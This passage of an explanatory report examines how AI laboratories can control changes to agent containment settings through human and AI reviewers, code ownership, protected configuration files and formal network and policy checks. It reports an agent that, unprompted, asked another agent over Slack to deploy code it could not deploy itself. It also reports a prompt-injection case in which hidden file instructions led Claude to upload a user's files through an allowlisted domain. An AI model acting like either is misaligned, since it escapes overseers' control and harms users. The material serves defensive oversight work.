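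One approver might write that agents can download sample files, and the other that agents can exchange files with a public site. The disagreement would reveal the possible upload route. If both mentioned only downloads, the procedure would miss that route, so it helps to choose approvers with different knowledge, such as one who understands the loader and one who understands the network.

### What code reviewers miss

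Experiments with programmers suggest that a reviewer's instructions matter at least as much as the number of reviewers. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, asked developers to find vulnerable code planted in a web application. The study therefore measured what people can find when they know they are looking for flaws, a warning that a colleague reviewing a routine pull request doesn't get.

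Reviewers are much more likely to find a vulnerability when they are told that the change contains one. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a well-known flaw that was easy to detect. Many of those who had missed it found it after the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability, so they had the necessary knowledge but had not been using it.

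Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a milder instruction in an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and its flaws.

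The eightfold increase sounds large partly because the starting point was low. If the probability itself rose eightfold, at most one in eight reviewers found the flaw without the instruction, since no probability can exceed 100%. Many may still have missed it with the instruction.

This result is a reason to classify changes by whether they affect containment, even if the laboratory never adds a second approver. A label such as "this changes what models can reach" takes little effort to add and gives the existing reviewer a reason to think about security. Two reviewers who think they are approving a test fixture could easily be worse than one who knows she is approving network access. The effect might fade if the label appeared on every other pull request, and a single experiment would not show this because participants have no time to get used to it.

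Serious flaws are also rarer in real reviews than in experiments. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined Chromium OS, an open-source operating system with mandatory code review. From 404,878 reviews, the researchers identified 516 in which reviewers had caught a security defect, or about one in 785. They compared these with 239 security defects that reviewers had missed and that later appeared in the project's bug records.

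The study's case-control design can help explain why some defects escape, but it can't provide the miss rate needed for the earlier calculation. The researchers found the successful reviews by searching for keywords and checking the results by hand, and they found the escaped defects in a separate database. Either method can miss cases, and neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered. So 516 out of 755, or 68%, isn't a reliable estimate of the share of defects that reviewers caught.

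All of these studies were done before coding agents wrote most of the code at leading laboratories. An agent can attach a fluent explanation to every change, which might prime reviewers more strongly than a colleague's brief note. But reviewers might also be more suspicious of an agent than of a colleague. Chen and Stratton's data on review comments can't show which effect is stronger.

A laboratory could measure its own approvers' catch rate by occasionally giving them a harmful test change that the system will never deploy. If one reviewer caught 28 of 40 such tests in a year, her measured catch rate would be 70%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Giving the same tests to two reviewers separately would also show how often they miss the same ones. Staff should know that the laboratory runs such tests, and knowing this might keep them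 more alert.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence of how two-person approval would perform. A permission prompt interrupts the person who wants the task finished and covers a single action, usually while the agent waits. A pull request shows the complete change and can go to someone else, who can spend an hour investigating it.

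Still, users paid less attention to each permission prompt as the number grew, and the same could happen with pull requests. An approver who receives three containment changes a week can look up each new destination. If she receives 30 a day, she may start approving them as carelessly as users approve prompts. Requiring a second approver doubles the number of reviews, so unless the laboratory hires more reviewers or makes fewer changes, every review could become less careful.

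Anthropic's most effective response was to ask for approval less often. It introduced a sandbox that let Claude Code work freely inside set limits, which cut permission prompts by 84%. A laboratory could similarly require two approvals for changes that loosen a limit and one for changes that only tighten limits.

Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approved roughly twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose work is visible, but it suits containment changes poorly because a bad allowlist entry may have no noticeable effect until an agent uses it months later.

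### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

An AI reviewer is an appealing choice for the second approval because it doesn't get tired after 30 pull requests. By default, according to GitHub, Copilot's reviews leave comments and do not count toward required approvals. Administrators have been able to let its approvals count since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel an earlier approval.

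The announcement mentions no exception for pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent. If there is none, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that was written and approved by AI and that no person has read. A laboratory that uses the feature should keep containment files out of the permitted paths. The list of permitted paths then helps protect containment, so any edit to it needs the same review as a change to the sandbox.

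SLSA's definition requires a human approver, so an AI approval cannot satisfy Level 4. NIST's control likewise requires two accountable individuals. These rules concern responsibility, and they would apply even if AI reviewers were better than people at finding flaws.

AI reviewers are already fairly good at finding some flaws. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 1,088 changes to open-source software, each containing a working security flaw that another AI had hidden. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. A flaw counted as caught only if it no longer worked in the reviewer's final version of the code.

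This scoring is stricter than a containment rule would need. A reviewer that rejected a change but repaired the wrong part of the code was scored as a miss, even though the rejection alone could stop the change at a laboratory. GPT-6-Sol left the flawed code untouched in only 21 cases, about 2% of the total, and Sonnet 5 did so in 125, about 12%. If it only had to approve or reject changes, GPT-6-Sol might therefore catch more flaws than its 91% score indicates.

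An AI reviewer might also reject many harmless changes. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so their results could come from a perceptive reviewer or from one that objects to almost everything. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 containment changes, 20 of them harmful, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would produce 18 correct warnings and 499 false ones, so only about one warning in 29 would be correct. People who handle those warnings may soon start dismissing them.

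*CyberDual* tested AI reviewers on memory errors in C and C++ programs, a kind of flaw that an allowlist does not have. When writing code, the models in Wu and colleagues' tests did best on memory errors and worst on unwritten policies. If models show the same pattern when reviewing, they could do considerably worse on containment changes than they did in *CyberDual*.

The results are more useful for judging whether AI reviewers make independent mistakes. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all the flaws but only 69% of those that Sonnet 5 had missed. A second reviewer from another company therefore helped, but less than you would expect from its overall score. If the three reviewers' misses had been independent, fewer than two of the 1,088 flaws would have got past all of them, but 28 did.

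Some of that overlap exists because certain flaws are hard for every reviewer to catch, so it doesn't prove that the models reason alike. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The two Claude reviewers shared many misses on single changes in which the hidden flaw accompanied or imitated a real fix, scoring 0.69. On long series of changes, no pair of reviewers scored above 0.24.

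Clinton argues that reviewers with separate, narrow assignments do not share blind spots. That could still be right, because the reviewers in this test all had the same assignment. But the 0.69 score is a reason for Anthropic to test the claim on containment changes before relying on it. A laboratory could give two Claude reviewers different assignments, run both on the same set of harmful test changes, and count how many both miss.

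Writing its own tests also seems to help a reviewer catch flaws. Sonnet 5 wrote no test input of its own in 60% of the reviews where it missed the flaw, compared with 27% of those where it caught it. Part of the difference may be that reviewers are more likely to test code they already suspect. Still, review rules could require an AI reviewer of containment changes to run a connection test in a copy of the sandbox and attach the result, which people can check more easily than the AI's reasoning.

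On this evidence, an AI reviewer is a sensible addition to two human approvers but a poor replacement for either. It can read every change, including those that a tired person would skim, and a model from another company may catch problems that the author's own model family overlooks. If the human approvers see its approval first, however, they may accept it without checking the change themselves, as a nurse may accept a dose that a colleague has just read out. The laboratory can avoid this by having them record their decisions before the system shows them the AI's.

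## Separate repositories and separate ownership of containment settings

Requiring two approvals achieves little if a change can reach the running system by a route that needs none. Separation closes such routes by restricting which people and programs can change a setting. Separation can mean any of four arrangements, and a laboratory can have one without the others.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
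|---|---|---|
| The settings have their own repository | Edits by people and agents with no write access there | Changes to code elsewhere that the settings depend on |
| The settings share a repository but have their own owners | Merging an edit without an owner's approval | Edits to files that nobody listed, and to the list of owners |
| Only a separate account can deploy the settings | An author putting her own edit into the running system | A harmful edit that the deployment system passes on unexamined |
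| A system the agent cannot write to enforces the limit | An agent changing its own limit while it works | A wrong limit set by someone who does have access |

In the data-loading example, the agent could not write to the proxy directly, and a deployment system copied the allowlist there only after the merge. But the allowlist had no owner, so the engineer's colleague could approve the new line even though neither of them was responsible for containment.

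### Owners for files in a shared repository

On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS assigns people or teams to parts of a repository. A laboratory might write:

```
*                      @lab/engineering
/containment/          @lab/containment
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @lab/containment
```

The asterisk makes the engineering team the owner of every file that no later line assigns to someone else. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub requests a review from the containment team when a pull request edits a file in that team's folder. The team's approval is optional until an administrator turns on branch protection and requires approval from a code owner. If a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, so the rule does not by itself require two people to approve a change.

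The last line of the example makes the containment team the owner of the CODEOWNERS file, so that edits to the file are reviewed as containment changes. Anyone with write access to the repository can edit it. GitHub applies the version on the branch a pull request would merge into, so a pull request that changes the owners still needs approval from the old ones. But without the last line, the whole engineering team would own the file, and one engineer's approval could remove the containment team from every later review.

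Mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file tend to remove owners rather than block merges. When two lines match the same path, GitHub follows the later one. If an engineer tidying the file added a line at the bottom that gave all `.yaml` files to another team, that team would become the owner of an allowlist in that format, even if nobody had touched the containment folder. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax, assigns no owner when the named team lacks write access, and ignores the whole file if it is over 3 MB. GitHub lists syntax errors and shows who owns each file, so a laboratory could check every day that the allowlist still belongs to the right team.

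### Settings a coding agent may not edit

Ownership rules apply when someone merges a change, but a coding agent on an engineer's machine can edit files long before that, including some that control the agent itself.

Codex keeps its own settings folder read-only, and OpenAI gives the same protection to the folder where Git, the version-control program, stores a project's history. Claude Code has a longer list of protected paths, which includes its own settings, the Git folder, and files that run automatically when a terminal opens. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the strength of this protection depends on the mode:

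- In modes that ask the user, the prompt can offer to allow edits to Claude's settings folder for the rest of the session.
- In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model called the classifier decides.
- In the mode that skips permission checks, the edit goes through at once. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, recommends a stricter rule. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says agents must be blocked from writing to agent configuration files, wherever they are, and users should not be able to approve exceptions. A person who wants to change such a file has to edit it by hand.

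NVIDIA sells products for building and running AI. Its advice draws on its team's experience and gives no figures for how often such edits cause harm. The advice covers one threat, hidden instructions in material an agent reads, and excludes harm from an agent's inaccurate output. But blocking writes works regardless of why the agent tried to write, so it would also stop a careless edit.

Inside a laboratory, the same rule would mean that agents never edit containment files, even when assigned to. An agent could still suggest the text for a person to type in. That person would then be responsible for the edit, but might read the suggestion no more closely than someone approving the agent's pull request. The change would also appear under the person's name, which would make it harder to search for other mistakes by the same model.

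Claude Code also treats loosening and tightening differently, which seems more useful for a laboratory to copy. A project's shared settings file can contain rules that allow actions, deny them, or make Claude Code ask first. In an interactive session, the rules that allow actions apply only after the user agrees to trust the folder, while the others apply without that agreement. The shared file also cannot select auto mode or the mode without permission checks. A laboratory could design its sandbox template the same way, letting any project tighten its own sandbox but only a file owned by the containment team loosen one.

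### Enforcement outside the agent's reach

Protecting a settings file only helps if the program that enforces it is hard to bypass. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, "not the model", enforces permission rules, so the rules still apply when the model misreads its instructions. But NVIDIA points out that such a program can only check a command before it starts. It cannot monitor or control the programs the command launches, whereas the operating system can restrict all of them. Even an agent that gained control of its own machine would have no write access to a proxy on a separate machine.

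Companies can also set limits centrally for all their engineers. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. A company can therefore restrict engineers to certain sandbox modes by listing the permitted modes as a requirement, but engineers can switch out of a mode that is only set as a default.

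*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the requirements the company sets for its own staff. Codex must run in a sandbox, either read-only or with writing limited to the workspace. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Engineers cannot change these requirements, but an AI reviewer can approve some requests to go beyond the sandbox without a person considering them.

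Central settings have no effect until they reach the machine. As of mid-2026, Codex applied requirements from OpenAI's servers on a "best-effort basis". If it had no valid saved copy and could not download one, it started without them. Claude Code similarly starts without central settings by default on a machine that has never received them, although an administrator can make it refuse to start instead.

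Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes settings delivered this way as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". For stronger enforcement, it recommends installing the settings on company-managed devices, where the operating system can stop users from editing them. *Admin config*, from the French developer Mistral AI, gives a similar warning about Mistral's own coding tool. It calls central configuration "a distribution mechanism, not a security control" and advises customers to enforce firm limits on the server as well.

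A laboratory is better placed than many of these customers because it can control the machines its agents use. Clinton reports that Anthropic moved its developers' coding from laptops to remote virtual machines, where an allowlist limits the agents' traffic.

Moving a limit out of the repository can also remove it from review. To change Claude Code's server-managed settings, an owner of the organisation's account edits and saves them in a web console. Running copies check for updates every hour. Anthropic logs the old and new values, but its instructions include no pull request or second approver, so one person can loosen a limit for everyone. Claude Code asks users to approve some risky settings before it applies them, including several that weaken the sandbox's isolation, but it applies those settings without asking in runs with nobody at the keyboard. A laboratory that used such a console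 would need its own rule that two people must agree before anyone saves a change.

It can also be hard to tell which limit applies. When an organisation delivers settings in several ways, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most settings in the others, according to Anthropic's *Managed settings*. When several teams keep their own files in one policy folder, Claude Code combines their lists of allowed domains. A domain that one team adds is allowed for everyone the policy covers, and no single team's file shows the full list.

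Some agents are outside the central policy. The customer version of Claude Tag does not receive server-managed settings, so administrators have to configure it separately. Anthropic may have a different arrangement for the internal version its staff use, which merges more than half of the company's code. Any laboratory with several kinds of agent should still check that its central policy reaches each of them.

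### When one agent asks another to deploy

Anthropic's agent for investigating faults could post in company channels but had no permission to deploy code. After a model upgrade, Clinton writes, the agent contacted another Claude agent that could write code and asked it over Slack to push a fix. Nobody had told the first agent to do this, and a human review gate caught the attempt.

Permission to post in company channels, which looks harmless in a list, became a possible route to deployment because an agent with wider access could read the messages. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundary has to include its access to other agents, and that the boundary should depend on access and actions rather than on the model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do.

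A laboratory can estimate this wider access. Let *D*(*a*) be everything agent *a* can do directly, and let *R*(*a*) be the set of agents it can reach by message, including itself and any it can reach through others. The most it could bring about is then

*E*(*a*) = ⋃ *D*(*b*), taken over every agent *b* in *R*(*a*)

Suppose twelve agents share a channel and one of them can edit the egress allowlist. A list of direct permissions shows that access for one agent, but *E* includes it for all twelve. Adding an agent to a channel can therefore be a loosening change, even if nobody edits a permission. *E* is an upper limit, since the agent with access may refuse a request or a human gate may block the edit. If every agent can message every other, *E* is the same for all of them. The laboratory could make *E* smaller by having the agent with access accept requests only from named people.

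Clinton describes one case and gives no details of the fix or of how often agents make such requests. In that case, withholding deployment rights from one agent did not stop it from seeking deployment through another. The behaviour appeared after a model upgrade, and Clinton mentions no change to the agent's permissions. If there was none, a rule that covered only permission changes would not have triggered a review. It would make sense to reassess what each agent can reach whenever a new model takes over its role.

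Approval rules that rely on the requester also fall short in this case, because no person had requested the deployment. A pull request from the second agent would list that agent as its author, and a reviewer might not learn that another agent had prompted it. The system should record where each request began. If no person requested a containment change, a person should have to take responsibility for it before an independent approver considers it.

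Anthropic now treats messages between agents on Slack as normal. It logs them, gives each agent a single-purpose identity with minimal permissions, and advises that agents coordinate in the same channels as people. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews messages to other agents before delivery. By default, it also blocks an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved.

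These blocks depend on a model's judgement, so they cannot replace rules in the repository. Anthropic lets Claude Code in auto mode push to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one. It notes that the repository's branch protection still applies. If a laboratory has not set up branch protection, an agent's change could reach the main branch without a pull request.

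### Whether containment settings need their own repository

The best reason to keep containment settings in a separate repository is to limit how many people and agents have write access to them. On GitHub, write permission covers a whole repository, so an agent that can write product code in a shared repository can also write to the containment folder, and only the merge rules keep its edits out of the protected branch. The agent would need no write permission for a separate repository, because it could edit its own copy and propose the changes from there.

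A separate repository also makes stricter defaults easier to set. Administrators could require two human approvals for every change, ignore approvals from AI reviewers and forbid agents to merge, without slowing down product teams. Because the containment team would own the whole repository, a misplaced ownership rule for `.yaml` files could not give someone else ownership of the allowlist.

Keeping containment settings in a separate repository makes their history only slightly clearer than keeping them in their own folder of a shared repository. If a laboratory merges 1,000 changes a day and five of them affect containment, those five are hard to spot in the full list, but standard tools can show the history of that folder alone.

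A laboratory that kept containment settings in a separate repository would lose the ability to change them and other code in a single step. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* lists such atomic changes among the benefits of keeping most of the company's software in one repository, which had a billion files and tens of thousands of developers. Google still separates ownership within that repository. *How Google Manages Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Monorepo*, an engineer's summary, explains that any folder can contain a file listing its owners.

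Without atomic changes, code and policy can become incompatible. Suppose the proxy's developers rename the field `allowed_domains` to `egress_allow`. In a shared repository, one pull request can change both the proxy and the allowlist. With two repositories, one change has to merge first, so a new proxy may read an old allowlist that lacks the field it expects. If the proxy then blocks all traffic, people will notice within minutes. If it treats the missing field as "no restrictions", every sandbox has unrestricted network access, and people may not notice because all the usual jobs still work.

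The safe procedure takes three changes instead of one. The developers first release a proxy that accepts both names, then the containment team updates the list, and then the developers remove the old name. If a fault later forces the developers to roll back the proxy, they also have to check that the earlier version can read the current list.

Reviewers can lose context as well. In the data-loading example, a reviewer in a separate repository would see the new domain but not the loader, and could not easily tell whether the program only downloads files. The requester would have to explain what the loader does in the pull request, and her explanation could influence the reviewer. She might also ask for more access than she needs, to avoid making a second request to another team. A link to the loader's code would help if the reviewer has permission to read it and takes the time.

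A separate repository would also miss some changes that matter. More than half of the relevant commits in Hossen's study did not touch the approved file, and moving that file elsewhere would not have changed this.

Facebook's approach was far more open. Every engineer could change the live configuration, according to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a summary of a paper by Tang and colleagues at the company. A 2015 summary of the same paper, under the same title, reports that thousands of engineers updated the site's configuration thousands of times a day. Configuration errors were a major source of outages, and the company built a common set of tools to manage the risk. The scale has since grown, and @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that thousands of employees at Meta, Facebook's parent company, regularly make such changes and that an update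 can reach more than a million servers in seconds.

Facebook's practice shows that a very large company can operate with wide access to its configuration, but the summaries include no comparison with a stricter system. Wide access also suits settings where people notice mistakes quickly, and people rarely notice an unnecessary allowlist entry quickly.

No AI laboratory seems to have published an account of moving its containment settings to a separate repository, so the choice rests more on reasoning than on experience. Dividing the files by type would avoid much of the mismatch between code and policy. Short lists whose format rarely changes, such as egress allowlists and tool permissions, could go in the separate repository. The proxy's code could stay in the shared one, owned by the containment team.

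Moving the lists is more useful if coding agents have write access to the shared repository, because they would lose the ability to edit the lists directly. If agents can already only propose changes from a copy, a correct owners file with branch protection gives almost the same protection with less work.

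## Formal checks and automated tests on containment changes

Short lists in a fixed format are easy to keep in a separate repository, and software can also analyse them completely. A program can work out what a set of firewall rules permits without relying on the author's description or an approver's attention. Microsoft has run such a program on its cloud network since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019).

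### Tests, invariant tests and formal checks

An ordinary test tries cases that somebody chose. In the data-loading example, one test confirmed that the loader could fetch its sample files.

An invariant test fails a change that breaks a stated property, such as "this sandbox cannot reach the internet". If the test works by trying 20 outside addresses, it will miss an opening that leads only to some other address.

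A formal check covers every case in a mathematical description of the system, called a formal model (unrelated to AI models). The cases can be too numerous to test one by one. For example, each packet of data crossing a network carries two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol number. In IPv4, the older version of internet addressing, these take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. A program that tried a billion of them a second would need about 640 trillion years, but a formal check can reason about whole ranges of addresses at once.

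Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues on its open source blog that tests of sample requests, such as whether Alice can view a document, catch only obvious problems. AWS is promoting its own policy tools there, and it doesn't mention that tests have the advantage of being able to examine the running system. If a settings file describes a sandbox with no internet access but the machine is online, a formal check of the file would pass, but a connection test would reveal the problem.

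### How a solver finds a hole in firewall rules

*Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) explains how Microsoft's program, SecGuru, works. Each of a router's rules permits or blocks packets with certain addresses, ports and protocols. The router applies the first rule that matches a packet and blocks any packet that matches no rule.

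A simplified router might have two rules:

1. Block traffic to port 445.
2. Permit traffic to network N.

Let *b* stand for "the packet is going to port 445" and *n* for "the packet is going to network N". The router permits a packet when

¬*b* ∧ *n*

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Now suppose an engineer tidies the file and swaps the two rules. A packet for network N meets the permission first, so the formula becomes simply *n*. The file contains exactly the same lines as before, and a reviewer could easily think nothing has changed.

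To find out what the swap opened, the engineer looks for a packet that the new rules permit and the old ones did not:

*n* ∧ ¬(¬*b* ∧ *n*)

This simplifies to *n* ∧ *b*. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, would return a packet addressed to port 445 on network N. That packet disproves the claim that the swap changed nothing.

With thousands of rules, the procedure is the same:

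1. SecGuru translates each rule into a condition on a packet's addresses, ports and protocol.
2. It combines the conditions in the way the device would. Some of Microsoft's firewalls ignore the order of the rules and let any matching block override every permission, so they need a different formula.
3. An engineer states a property in the same terms, for example that no traffic from the internet may reach a certain range of addresses. Jayaraman and colleagues call this a contract.
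4. The solver searches for a packet that breaks the contract.
5. If the solver proves that no such packet can exist, the contract holds for every packet the formulas can describe.

SecGuru examines one set of rules at a time, but traffic from a sandbox may pass through several devices. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, Amazon's tool for checking whole networks. Tiros combines a general description of how network components behave, a snapshot of one customer's network and a question, such as whether the internet can reach any machine by remote login, and it sends no packets. It can also check whether one machine can reach another through any number of machines in between. This matters for containment because a sandbox with no internet access may be able to log in to a server that has it.

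Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, worked with AWS on a Tiros-based system that checks new network designs before deployment. The system proves that the designs contain no path through which an attacker could take data out. An AI lab would want almost the same guarantee for its sandboxes.

*Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, describes a later Amazon tool. When no network path exists, the tool finds one that would open if certain settings changed. Its developers built it for troubleshooting, but a laboratory could use it to check whether a single mistaken line would put a sandbox online.

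### What a new policy permits that the old one did not

Access policies state who may do what to which files or services. AWS analyses them with Zelkova, a tool described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues. In AWS's policy language, a request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and no statement denies it. Zelkova translates policies into formulas with the same meaning, then uses solvers to determine whether one policy permits everything another permits.

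The paper illustrates this with a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Unlike X, Y lets students read the class roster, and it lets anybody outside the university read the answers, because its only "deny" statement names students. A reader might still mistake Y for a simpler version of X, because it permits everything X permits and keeps the answers from students.

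For a comparison of two policies, Zelkova returns one of four results, or "unknown" if it cannot decide. These results match the definitions of loosening and tightening changes closely:

| Result for the new policy | Meaning | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Both policies permit the same requests | Neither loosening nor tightening |
| Less permissive | It removes access and adds none | Tightening |
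| More permissive | It adds access and removes none | Loosening |
| Incomparable | It adds some access and removes some | Loosening, because part of the access is new |
| Unknown | The tool could not interpret the policy or ran out of time | A person has to decide |

AWS has offered customers this comparison since 2023. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* works through an example in which the old policy lets users start and stop a virtual server if the server's "Owner" tag matches their name. The new policy allows the same two actions but leaves out the condition. In simplified form, the formulas are:

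Old: (*action* = start ∨ *action* = stop) ∧ *owner* = *user*

New: (*action* = start ∨ *action* = stop)

The symbol ∨ means "or". A request by one user to stop a colleague's server satisfies the new formula but not the old one, so the check returns "FAIL". The check catches this loosening even though the change only deletes text.

This kind of comparison suits loosening changes because it uses the old policy as the standard, so nobody has to list in advance everything that should be forbidden. The result doesn't depend on how the author describes the change. The comparison would also detect a loosening change in a file that an agent rewrote completely, where a line-by-line diff shows every line as different.

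However, "FAIL" here means only that access has grown, which may be what the laboratory wants. In the data-loading example, the check would flag the new domain whether or not the project needed it. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that conform to their standards and inspect the others more deeply. For containment, this would let approvers concentrate on the changes that add access.

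Approvers also need a readable summary of the traffic a change newly allows. SecGuru groups these packets into ranges, which an approver can judge much more easily than millions of separate packets. In one example, an engineer adds a rule meant to let replies through, and SecGuru's report lists six kinds of packet that the router now accepts from any address. Together, these cover all valid traffic of the rule's protocol except requests to open a connection.

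A comparison with the previous version accepts whatever that version allowed, so if the old allowlist was too broad, an equally broad new one passes. Small additions, each approved separately, can also add up to more access than anyone would have approved at once. AWS's example therefore also compares each new policy with a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum permissions. Another check in the example fails any policy that grants permission to stop logging or delete the system that records activity, which would catch some containment changes that disable checks.

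### Scale, speed and faults found

These tools are fast enough to run on every change. The table includes Batfish, a tool for networks with equipment from several manufacturers (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, 2023). Batfish uses the configuration files to work out how the network would route traffic, then checks the result against stated properties. Microsoft's RCDC checks the forwarding tables that determine where data-centre routers send each packet.

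| Tool | What it checks | Reported scale | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelkova | Access policies | A few million to tens of millions of checks a day | 99% within 160 milliseconds |
| Tiros | Paths through AWS networks | 10,000 network snapshots in a speed test | Median of 1.39 seconds with the faster solver |
| SecGuru | Firewall and router rules | Thousands of devices | Typically a fraction of a second |
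| RCDC | Routing in data centres | Over 5 billion solver queries a day | Minutes for all routers |
| Batfish | Whole networks | Up to 2,735 devices in tests | About 5 minutes for the largest network and 100 queries |

The RCDC query count comes from Microsoft's *Network verification*. Most of the figures are several years old, so current versions may be faster. Speed also depends on the question. In one artificial network of 10,000 machines, Tiros's usually faster solver took almost an hour, while the other took 81 seconds.

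The developers report finding real faults, but mostly don't count them. Jayaraman and colleagues mention "several instances" in which SecGuru stopped an incorrect change. They also used it to clean up a list of more than 3,000 router rules that had grown through manual edits over several years. Updates to the list had often caused outages. Engineers checked each edit against a growing set of contracts, and cut the list to fewer than 1,000 lines without a major outage. Microsoft says its data-centre checks have found configuration mistakes, software bugs, faulty hardware and errors that staff introduced while troubleshooting.

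*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports that an early version of Batfish found many violations in the networks of two large universities, and that the operators confirmed most of them were configuration errors. In another case, an engineer planned to change two devices to switch a network to a new provider, but found after several rounds of checks with Batfish that ten needed changes.

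All of these accounts come from people who built the tools. They show that formal checks find mistakes people miss, but they don't report what share of harmful changes the checks catch or compare the checks with careful review. The catch rate *c* in the earlier cost calculation is therefore as uncertain for formal checks as it is for a second approver. Running the checks costs very little per change, and most of the expense is in building the formal model and deciding which properties to check.

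*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk, describes building a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. That is surely right for a plain list of three domains, since a short script can report which ones are new. A solver becomes more useful when wildcards, exceptions, conditions and rule order interact.

Backes and colleagues describe two AWS policies that differ only in a prefix on one condition. The first accepts messages only from a named source. The second also accepts requests that state no source, which lets anyone send messages. Zelkova marks the second policy as open to the world, but few reviewers would notice the difference.

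Companies other than Amazon and Microsoft can use these methods too. Stedi, which sells software for handling business data, built its own checker on Microsoft's free solver, Z3, to help show that its staff can never access customer data (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*). A laboratory could use an existing tool for standard cloud settings but would need its own formal model for a proxy it built itself.

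Formal checks could be especially useful for AI-written infrastructure code, because agents write many changes and each check takes the same time whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Much of the research on AI-written Terraform files has relied on security scanners, many of which look for known patterns in the text. Backes and colleagues warn that pattern checks on access policies can give wrong answers because they don't fully account for what the policy means. A formal comparison avoids that problem, but an agent that can retry until a check passes may satisfy the property as written and still miss its purpose.

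### Invariant tests at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two brief descriptions of its invariant tests. Its *Alignment Risk Update* from April 2026 says the company automatically tests new infrastructure code "where appropriate" to make sure it doesn't break security invariants. For example, if two machines shouldn't be able to send each other traffic, a test checks that they can't. Anthropic says this makes both mistakes and malice easier to notice.

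This example is close to what a containment rule needs, because one of the machines could be a sandbox. Anthropic doesn't say whether the test sends real traffic or analyses the settings. A test that sends traffic covers only the connections it tries, while one that analyses the settings could cover every connection but might miss a difference between the settings and the running machines.

Clinton's August account adds that the invariant tests trigger additional manual reviews. Manual review makes sense because a failed test may mean that the change is wrong or that the invariant is out of date. If an engineer deliberately connects two machines that used to be separate, the test should fail, and someone then has to decide whether to keep the old rule.

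Neither document lists the invariants or reports how often changes break them. Anthropic also doesn't say which infrastructure code it considers "appropriate" for such tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of its containment the tests cover.

### When the formal model differs from the running system

A proof applies to the formal model, which may not match the equipment. Brown and colleagues found that most such errors in Batfish came from router behaviour that manufacturers had never documented. Differences between versions of router software, which people commonly blame, were rarely the cause. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter incoming routes with a named set of rules that does not exist, and the manual does not specify what the router does in that case.

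The Batfish team now builds small networks with real router software, including unusual configurations, and compares their behaviour with Batfish's predictions. It also runs two separate analysis programs and looks for disagreements between them. These checks have greatly reduced the number of errors but do not guarantee that the model is right. A laboratory could test a formal model of its egress proxy in the same way and repeat the tests whenever it upgrades the proxy.

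Engineers can still find serious mistakes with an imperfect model of a system, and Brown and colleagues say that Batfish did not need complete accuracy to be useful. But a counterexample is easier to trust than a proof, because engineers can try a counterexample on the real system, while a mistaken proof gives them nothing to try.

The files may also be out of date. Brown and colleagues found that changes made outside the normal process are common in most networks, and Jayaraman and colleagues often traced deviations in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to staff debugging live problems. To catch this drift, both tools also run on configurations collected from the network.

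### When the property is the wrong one

A system can satisfy a property that turns out to be inadequate, as Anthropic's case of data leaving Claude Cowork through an approved domain shows. The domain belonged to Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload a user's other files through that API to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy let the traffic through because the domain was on its allowlist.

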